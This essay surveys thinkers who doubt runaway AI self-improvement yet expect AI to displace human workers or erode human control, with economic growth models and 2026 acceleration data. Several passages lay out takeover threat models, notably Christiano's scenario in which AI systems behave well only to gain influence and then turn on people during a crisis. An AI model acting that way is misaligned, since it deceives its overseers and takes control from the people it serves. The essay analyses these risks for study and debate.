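# Skeptics of runaway AI self-improvement who still expect humans to be displaced or lose control

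## What do these skeptics deny, and what do they still expect?

Skeptics of runaway AI self-improvement doubt that an AI could make itself smarter so quickly that one small project overtakes the rest of the world. Some of them still expect AI to take over most human work, and a few expect humans to lose their say in how society runs. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the engineer Eric Drexler, and a group of researchers who in 2025 named a slow loss of human influence "gradual disempowerment". These forecasters disagree about how fast the change will happen, what humans stand to lose, and whether losing it would be a disaster.

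Arguments about AI often combine the claim that AI will improve itself explosively with the claim that humans will lose their place in the world, though either can be true without the other. The idea of an explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than they are at designing machines, so it could build a smarter machine, which could then build one smarter still. People probably join the two claims because such an explosion could easily lead to humans losing their place.

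Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the most prominent believer in runaway AI self-improvement, has described a version of it that ends well for people. In a blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background, leaving people to steer their own lives. Hanson was not reassured, because he thought many people would take the attempt to build such a superintelligence as an act of war.

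Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control through incremental gains in AI, without an intelligence explosion or any AI plotting to seize power. In their account, firms hand work to machines that do it better or more cheaply, governments do the same because rival governments do, and those that hold out fall behind.

### Foom, takeoff and control

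In a *foom*, a small AI project improves itself so fast that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson approached the idea through an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. UberTool sells almost nothing. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool-builders more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. A foom follows the same pattern, with an AI that rewrites its own code in place of the tools.

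Starting small and staying apart from everyone else matter to this definition as much as speed does. Yudkowsky would still count a foom that took two years. He pointed out that a week and a century are close together when measured in steps of a two-gigahertz processor (about 10^15 and 10^19), so he expected any foom to look quick to a human but did not base his argument on a particular number of days. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

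*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "slow" and "fast" describe its speed and smoothness. A takeoff can be fast without being a foom, if thousands of firms share in it. Hanson, for example, expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, at some point in the next few centuries. After that, the world economy may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

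A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If foom gave one project such a lead, that project could impose its goals on everyone else rather than having to bargain, trade, hire and compete like any other. The gradual forecasts don't depend on any actor gaining this advantage.

*Displacement* means that AI does the work humans did, so little human labour is needed. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer steer what their society does, which could happen even if they are unharmed and live comfortably. Writers use the phrase "gradual loss of control" in two ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues describe how human influence could gradually and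 permanently disappear without such an event, and without anyone being able to say exactly when it was lost.

### Four things humans could lose

Humans could lose their jobs, their share of the world's wealth, their political control, or their lives. People discussing AI shift between these outcomes, so two people can seem to disagree when one is predicting unemployment and the other is denying extinction.

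Most accounts of gradual displacement start with jobs. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments to labour have made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and they describe a future in which that share tends toward zero because AI has become a better substitute for human thinking in every area. This alone need not make anyone poor, since people could live on returns from capital they own or on money the state redistributes.

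People can grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks. If humans own everything today and later own a tenth of an economy that has grown a hundredfold, they will be ten times as rich but will no longer own most of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep their purchasing power while their economic influence fades. Hundredfold growth is just under seven doublings, which might take about two years at the pace Hanson has in mind.

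People can lose political control even if they keep their wealth and still hold elections. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies. They try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. He also imagines military leaders whose automated institutions ignore their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and are freer to ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position.

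Kulveit and colleagues think humans could plausibly go extinct through what they call *absolute disempowerment*, in which AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper. But they would also call a permanent loss of human influence an "existential catastrophe" even if everyone survived, so their use of the term doesn't necessarily imply deaths. Christiano separately estimates a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance of most humans dying because of one, though he warns that these are rough guesses that shift from day to day.

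People disagree about how closely these losses follow from one another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI to the loss of jobs, and from there to people who cannot afford to survive. But anyone who owns enough shares, or whose government still pays benefits, could lose their job and have enough to live on. In a foom, people could lose control, and then their lives, while nearly all of them still had jobs, which is why unemployment hardly figures in Yudkowsky's account.

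### The 2008 debate

The split between the two claims took shape in November and December 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that an imagined venture called UberTool had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built hypertext and the computer mouse partly to speed up its own work, and who lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky answered that human inventors have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. By 10 December Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, some sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected the one-week figure and allowed a number of years for the early stages. Neither changed the other's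 mind much, and they debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson argued that they would not, but he granted that "there is a chance he's right" and was glad that somebody was working on the possibility.

They disagreed about how concentrated and sudden the rise of machine intelligence would be, but both men thought it plausible that machines would one day far surpass people. An economist who followed the exchange, writing at Econlib, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came along, would arrive gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. People who doubt foom have been split over that plausibility ever since. A *low-risk skeptic* is someone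 who doubts foom and also doubts that AI will end human control in the foreseeable future.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are now the most prominent of these skeptics, through their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they expect AI to affect the economy and society slowly, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In this account, they also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, whose jobs will increasingly consist of controlling AI. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that they argue from history that new technologies normally displace some jobs and create others, with real pain in the short run.

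### Six positions side by side

The table compares these views. "Open" means the author takes no clear position on that point. Yudkowsky's row is based on his 2008 writing, and he has since become more pessimistic. According to *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a critique of his later book with Nate Soares, the book's thesis is that everyone is almost guaranteed to die if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

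| Author | Expected speed | One winner or many | Displacement | Loss of control | Does the author call it bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Very fast once it starts; two years would still count | One | Open | Yes, by default | Yes, unless the builders get the AI's values right |
| Hanson | About a decade of transition, then doublings every few months | Many | Yes | Partial: weaker control over single ventures | No, on the whole |
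| Christiano | Rapid, perhaps over several years | Many | Implied; he writes about human reasoning, not jobs | Yes, if AI systems do not try to do what people intend | Yes |
| Drexler | Accelerating; exact pace open | Many services | Potentially thorough | Open; human goals guide the services in his model | Open; he expects new risks and new opportunities |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Incremental; no jump needed | Many | Yes, in almost all roles | Yes, unless people find a way to prevent it | Yes, an existential catastrophe |
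| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow | Open; they regard monopolies as normal | Partial: some jobs go, others appear | No | No, though with short-run pain |

Only Hanson closely fits the description of someone who rejects runaway self-improvement ("foom") and still expects machines to displace humans. He gives foom a small probability but expects an economy in which ordinary humans cannot compete for work, and he has explained both views. He expects that economy to come about mainly through *emulations*, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Unlike everyone else who foresees displacement, he is cheerful about it. He argues that companies already have trouble controlling their managers, and that even if AI made such trouble two or four times as costly, humans as a whole would still have a rich and growing future.

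Christiano only partly fits this group. He rejects the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, but he does not rule out fast growth. In *What failure looks like*, he names a fast takeoff as a key risk factor and concedes that a fast enough one would make his expectations start to look like the stock image. He describes humans slowly losing influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, which he calls "going out with a whimper". This can give way to a "bang", in which automated systems that behaved well only to gain influence stop behaving well during some crisis and humans lose control altogether.

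Some readers have missed that second half. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that the wording of Christiano's original draft led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was relatively unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues also say he argues that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although the passage they quote from him mentions "sudden breakdowns". He thinks a narrower scenario is unlikely, in which one system seizes power without warning in a world that has barely begun to use AI.

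In *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes *comprehensive AI services*, a form of general AI made up of many task-focused services, including services that develop new ones. He accepts that AI will speed up AI research, even to the point of recursive improvement, but he places that improvement in a distributed system of research and development, not in a single mind as Yudkowsky does. Human goals guide the services, and agents with their own plans are one product among others. What this model implies for humans depends on how people build and use the technology. People may well stay in charge, but Drexler also expects self-modifying agents to become easier to build in such a world, and he does not rule out that someone will build a dangerous one.

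Kulveit and colleagues hardly argue against foom, but ask what would happen without it. Someone who expects a foom next year could accept every step of their reasoning about a slower world. Doubting foom is also different from doubting progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, argues that these scenarios assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI technology will keep progressing without interruption. If AI stalled well short of human ability in most kinds of work, firms and governments would still need people, and the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have little effect.

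## Why might self-improving AI not run away?

For a foom to happen, one project has to find something so useful that the project outgrows everyone else before they can copy it. Hanson thinks, based on economic history, that innovation hardly ever works that way. Nearly all innovations are tiny compared with the world economy and come from many different firms, so whoever makes one gains only a small lead. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and that this earlier AI will already have changed the world a good deal. Economists have since tried to measure how quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns, and in 2026 the AI companies released figures on how much AI speeds up their own work.

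### Small innovations and many tools

Hanson frames the issue as "lumpiness", meaning whether progress comes in a few big jumps or many small ones. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that in every field the few most-cited papers collect a fairly small share of all citations, which suggests that most of the progress lies elsewhere. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total gain. He said that big ideas do occur, but they usually need many small ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still.

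The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Its results are better evidence of how much individual advances improve AI than citations to papers are. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster, or a little over 4 percent each. The average may include some larger gains, but a 4 percent gain is far too small to put one contestant well ahead of the others.

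Hanson also thinks that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. Industry relies mostly on specialised tools, and he expects minds to be similar. So an AI that found a better method for one kind of problem would be no better at most others, and would have to keep finding methods one at a time. He reads the research as showing that even human language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain. He said that evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates could change his mind.

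Language models fit this view poorly. GPT-3 appeared the year after the interview, and one broad approach to training now yields systems that write code, translate and do mathematics. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that GPT-3, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would advance one domain at a time. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about generality. But a very general system can still improve in small steps, as the speedrun suggests language models do, and Hanson's claim that no project gets far ahead depends mainly on the steps being small.

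### Reasoning from earlier growth eras

Hanson bases his estimate of the speed of the coming change on history. The arrival of humans, then farming, then industry each started an era in which the economy grew at a fairly steady rate, far faster than in the era before. If the pattern repeats, the economy would double every few months in the next era, as he forecasts, after a transition of about a decade. If "a few months" means three, growth would be about sixty times faster than it is now. He notes that a fully automated factory already has a doubling time of a few months, so the figure isn't physically absurd. He also thinks a jump to a still faster era might follow within a year or two.

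He doubts that one firm could keep such growth to itself. He concedes that each earlier revolution may have started from a single underlying innovation, but says those were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that even then growth sped up across large parts of the world at once.

Three growth rates give only two jumps to extrapolate from, which is very little. Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's worries, went further in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* and asked what justifies extrapolating at all. He imagines a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York. We would work out the effects of the blast to find out whether it would kill everyone on Earth, and nobody would object that economic transitions usually take longer than a few minutes. Shapira suspects that people can only tell whether a trend applies after they have worked out the causes involved, when the trend adds little to what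 they already know.

Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating rates and was only appealing to uncertainty. Shapira answered that fairly simple designs must exist for machines that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. His argument is a reason to take foom seriously, but it doesn't provide a rate either.

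Hanson and Shapira also disagreed about what a foom would require. Hanson says the project must stop others from using its key innovation while it grows, it must manage enormous internal coordination problems, and its product must be a full agent with its own plans, which behaves well in testing and very badly afterwards. Shapira thinks that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. A reader points out in a comment under his essay that the AI has such powers only after it has outgrown everyone, so they can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. A more ordinary explanation, from another comment, is that developers have no good measure of dangerous abilities and no mechanism that halts training when a model acquires them.

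### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a crude version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect as a good one. The crude version would therefore come first, and the world would start changing then. He thinks this pattern has held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

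Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it, and should attract investment. If a project could raise enough money to build an AI that takes over the world, then six months earlier someone would have found it worthwhile to spend half as much on an AI that only transforms the world. The later stages could still be fast. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described AI doubling the speed of the whole research field, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again three months after that.

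To make the disagreement precise, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Output now doubles every fifteen years, which is growth of a little under 5 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world has seen in modern history. Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, had used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his definition, at about 30 percent.

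A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that if AI can do everything humans do, the result of Christiano's test depends on whether AI output grows more or less than about threefold a year. Total output is then human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes total output from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 and total output was barely above 1, so the economy almost doubled in those four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only a third of human output, and the economy has grown by just a third in the preceding four years.

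At least one period in history would probably fail the test. AI Impacts looked for times when the world economy doubled without first doubling over a span four times as long, and found a candidate between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading.

Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff Speeds* that a technology can develop smoothly and still have abrupt effects. A nuclear pile in which each fission sets off 0.999 others on average dies down, while an almost identical pile in which each sets off 1.001 grows without limit. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano's argument that slightly worse AI will come before very capable AI also needs "before" to mean something like years, when it could mean five days. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises Yudkowsky as saying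 that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, and still shock those living through it.

Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is weak because evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring, not usefulness, and the ability to do science was a side effect that arrived suddenly. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so he expects it to climb steadily. In 2021 he forecast poor coding assistants, followed by slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before any takeover. That forecast has held up fairly well, though Yudkowsky also allowed for impressive systems along the way.

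Economic output may be a bad thing to measure. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI out of much of the economy, so that output stays on trend until a far more capable system takes over. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant argued that by 1700, when growth first looked unusual, the point of no return had already passed. So far the economic effect of AI is small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Yudkowsky can say he expected this before takeoff, but it also fits Christiano's view if takeoff has not started.

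### When improvement speeds up and when it fizzles

Economists have a standard model of research that makes the idea of a threshold more exact. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k · E^λ · S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, as in "50 percent a year", and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvement gets as software gets better and the easy gains run out.

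While humans do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as good does twice as much of it, so E is proportional to S. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as software improves if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio is r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort.

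If β is 1, λ equals r, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That ratio is 1.23 at r = 0.7 and 0.87 at r = 1.2. When r = 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so the whole infinite series takes 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first doubling. The table counts the first doubling as one unit of time.

| r | Length of the 10th doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
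|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 30 | 273 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has the same kind of threshold, and he is right that a small change across it alters the outcome. But growth past the threshold can be slow, so how far r is above 1 and how long each round of improvement takes matter as much as whether r crosses 1. At r = 1.01, each doubling is less than 1 percent shorter than the last, and the whole series takes about 145 times as long as the first doubling. A pile at 1.001 needs about 700 generations of neutrons to double, but it explodes quickly because each generation lasts a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took two months, 700 of them would take more than a century.

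An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a calm transition either. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would speed up at once whatever r is, and r would determine whether it then kept accelerating or slowed down. Suppose software quality doubles every year and automation cuts that to a month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes longer. After twelve doublings, which take four years in total, the pace is back to about one a year and the software is roughly 4,000 times better.

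The model holds r fixed, but r should fall as software nears whatever limits physics and mathematics set, so the infinite series never finishes. The model also leaves out the chips researchers need to run experiments, and the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and researchers. It covers only the quality of software, and an AI would need much more than good software to gain power over the world.

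### Does AI research run short of computing power?

Nobody knows whether r is above 1. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown, as in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill note that existing estimates imply a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they think the data are weak and the models probably wrong.

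The estimate of r depends heavily on the data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs tripled each year and use a 2024 study's estimate that algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, which puts r at exactly 1. But they list other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, from 1.5 times for the early stage of training at small scale to 10 times when every stage is counted. With the same growth in inputs, those two estimates give r values of about 0.4 and 2.1.

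The largest dispute is over computing power. AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of released models. Self-improving software adds automated researchers but not chips, so if a million of them have to share the same machines, most may have little to do.

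Suppose algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year while computing power grows fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold, with computing power counting for 40 percent of research effort and labour for 60 percent. Total effort then grows about 2.3-fold a year, and r measured against total effort is 1.5, high enough to suggest a runaway. If AI adds labour but the supply of chips stays fixed, however, each doubling of labour raises total effort only about 1.5-fold. The relevant r is then 0.9, and self-improvement slows down instead of running away.

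That example assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though at a worsening rate. If it can't, the limit is much stricter. Research effort could, for instance, be modelled as the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, a simple formula for two inputs that are both essential. If the two start out equal, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort, so no value of r would produce an explosion.

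Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits how much can be produced. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody is sure whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If small experiments remain informative, a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as software becomes more efficient. If only experiments near full scale are informative, efficiency gains don't help much, because the experiments keep getting bigger. Companies may also have bought chips for other reasons, such as serving customers or preparing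 for automated research, which would distort the estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues found that training algorithms have improved faster for very large models (by a factor of about 2.5 a year) than for small ones (1.5). Better algorithms may therefore need more computing power to be useful, in which case a software-only runaway would stall until someone built more data centres. But the pattern could also exist because companies were scaling up anyway and looked for algorithms that suited large models. If chips were scarce, they might look for different ones.

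Ho and Whitfill want experiments to settle these questions, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much of the apparent software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

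AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the company's median researcher spent close to zero on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. It also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Its 2025 models did better than the humans about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

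Spending and lines of code are inputs, though, and could rise enormously without AI improving any faster. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it happens if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is r. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

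They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If r is 1 and the third quantity is about 6.5, meeting the condition requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

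The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Sixteen points later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity and engineering is only one part of research. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, surveyed technical workers who reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent a point. Meeting the 15 percent condition over the whole period would have required a gain of around tenfold.

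On these numbers there is no self-sustaining acceleration, but the conclusion is fragile. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, as one of their listed estimates suggests, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent a point. The fourfold gain would then be enough, but the twofold gain would not. An average over sixteen points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is worth more now than it used to be. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This could mean that AI now contributes much more to research. It also means that research inputs are growing faster, and unless progress speeds up to match, r is lower than the 1 they assumed.

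Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of them overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speedrun gives some idea of how an acceleration might fade. METR asked six AI models to improve on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Human contestants had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain, much of it on ideas that failed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches impressively fast, but the fruit higher up may still need people. Gains can also be limited in size. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for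 example, can at most double its use of the chip. AI might speed up the parts of its own training that are easy to check while the other parts hold back overall progress, which would produce a burst of progress and then a return to something like the old pace.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a case for very fast progress that doesn't depend on r being above 1. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. This hardly shows while AI's share is small. Once the two are about equal, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. But much of AI's growth so far has come from spending, with the computing power used in the largest training runs rising about 4.5-fold a year, and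 spending can't grow like that for ever. Local opposition is already a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Calculations for a single company can also miss feedback that runs through the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which each developer's improvements fade out when it works alone, but the field speeds itself up because developers share what they find. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and copy one another's products, so some sharing happens even if companies don't want it to. This kind of acceleration could be as fast as the one Yudkowsky fears without putting any single project far ahead.

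## How could an economy of brain emulations displace humans?

Hanson's forecast requires only workers that can be manufactured, not an AI that improves itself. Firms today can add machines quickly, but a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade, which limits how fast the economy can expand. If a computer could run an emulation, a working copy of a particular person's brain, a firm that wanted a thousand more engineers could buy hardware and copy one good engineer a thousand times. The supply of workers would grow as fast as factories could build computers, competition would push pay down towards the cost of running a copy, and output would grow far faster than it ever has.

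Brain emulations could displace humans through copying, without needing greater intelligence. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to redesign them, apart from a limited set of tweaks. But firms could choose whom to copy, and he expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people, whom he likens to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The average worker would then be far more able than today's average, though no more able than the best humans. Firms would also save money on training, because they could train one copy and then duplicate it.

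The fall in pay depends on having many competitors, so no single project has to win, either. Hanson thinks that once firms have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs, and found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will settle within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. A company that owned the world's only emulation would have a strong incentive to charge more than that, so human wages would fall more slowly.

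### From helping workers to replacing them

Hanson's 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models two effects of machines on wages. Jobs depend on one another, so a cheap machine in one job raises the value of people's work in the others, just as better carriages once made horses more useful. It also lowers the value of work that competes with it directly, as cars did when they replaced horses. While machines do few jobs, the first effect is larger and wages rise. Once machines do most jobs, the second can be larger, and wages can fall.

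At first, a machine able to do a person's whole job costs far more than a person, so nobody builds one, and wages rise in step with output per head. But computers keep getting cheaper and wages keep rising until the machine is cheaper than a person. From then on, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, so wages fall with the price of computers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, build on this paper and point out that the machines needn't get cheaper. As long as someone could build a machine that does all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building.

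The paper's numerical example starts from a standard formula for output:

Output = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

L is the number of workers, M is the ordinary computers that help them, and K is all other capital, which for Hanson includes education as well as factories. A is the general level of technology. The exponent of 0.25 means that 1 percent more workers yields 0.25 percent more output. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only about 70 percent, as one would expect if land and other resources are limited.

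Hanson assumes that the human population grows 1.5 percent a year, that general technology improves 1 percent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. A halving every two years is a fall of 34.7 percent a year if it compounds continuously, as all the rates in this example do. Investors keep K growing at the same rate as output, which we can call g. The stock of computers grows at g plus 34.7 percent, because the same share of output buys more computers each year. While people do all the human-level work,

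g = 1% + 0.25 · 1.5% + 0.5 · g + 0.02 · (g + 34.7%)

Collecting the terms in g gives 0.48 · g = 2.07%. Output therefore grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years, which is close to what the world has been used to. Once machines can do every job more cheaply than people, the number of workers grows as fast as the number of computers, and the 0.25 joins the 0.02:

g = 1% + 0.5 · g + 0.27 · (g + 34.7%)

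Now 0.23 · g = 10.4%, so output grows 45 percent a year and doubles about every 18 months. The general equation is

g = (a + h·n + m·c) / (1 − k − m)

where a, n and c are the rates at which technology improves, the population grows and computers get cheaper. The letters h, k and m are the exponents on human labour, on other capital, and on computers together with machine workers.

Full automation makes the fraction's numerator about five times larger, because falling computer prices now help with 27 percent of production instead of 2 percent. It also roughly halves the denominator, because owners can spend output on workers as well as on machines, so more of this year's output can go into producing next year's.

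In this example, the machine workforce doubles about every ten months. After ten years, output is about 90 times larger and the wage has fallen to one thirty-second of what it was. This ruins people who live on wages, while anyone who holds on to a fixed share of the world's capital becomes much richer.

### How sturdy are these numbers?

Some customers may always want a human waiter or nurse. Hanson therefore tries a case in which exclusively human work has an exponent of 0.05, so people earn about 5 percent of output from it. The top of the fraction is then 8.7 percent and the bottom is 0.28.

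| Case | Exponent on human labour | Exponent on computers and machine workers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all human-level work | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| People keep 5 percent of output | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do everything | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth slows only a little, but wages now rise with output, at nearly 30 percent a year for each person. Even if pay first dropped by four fifths, in line with the exponent, it would return to its old level within six years. The collapse in wages therefore depends on there being almost nothing that customers will pay a human to do.

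Hanson treats technical progress as *exogenous*. In his model, technology improves at a set rate no matter how many people or machines work on it. The jump from 4.3 to 45 percent therefore involves no self-improvement, and the dispute over whether r is above 1 does not affect it.

Hanson calls the assumption conservative, but it also means that computers keep getting cheaper at the same rate, which accounts for nearly all of the extra growth. If computer prices stopped falling when machines took over every job, the equation would give long-run growth of 4.3 percent a year, the same as before. If prices halved every year instead of every two, output would double about every ten months. The faster case is plausible because the cost of running an AI also falls when its software improves. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly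 halved each year for that reason. But an emulation that nobody knows how to redesign would gain much less from better software.

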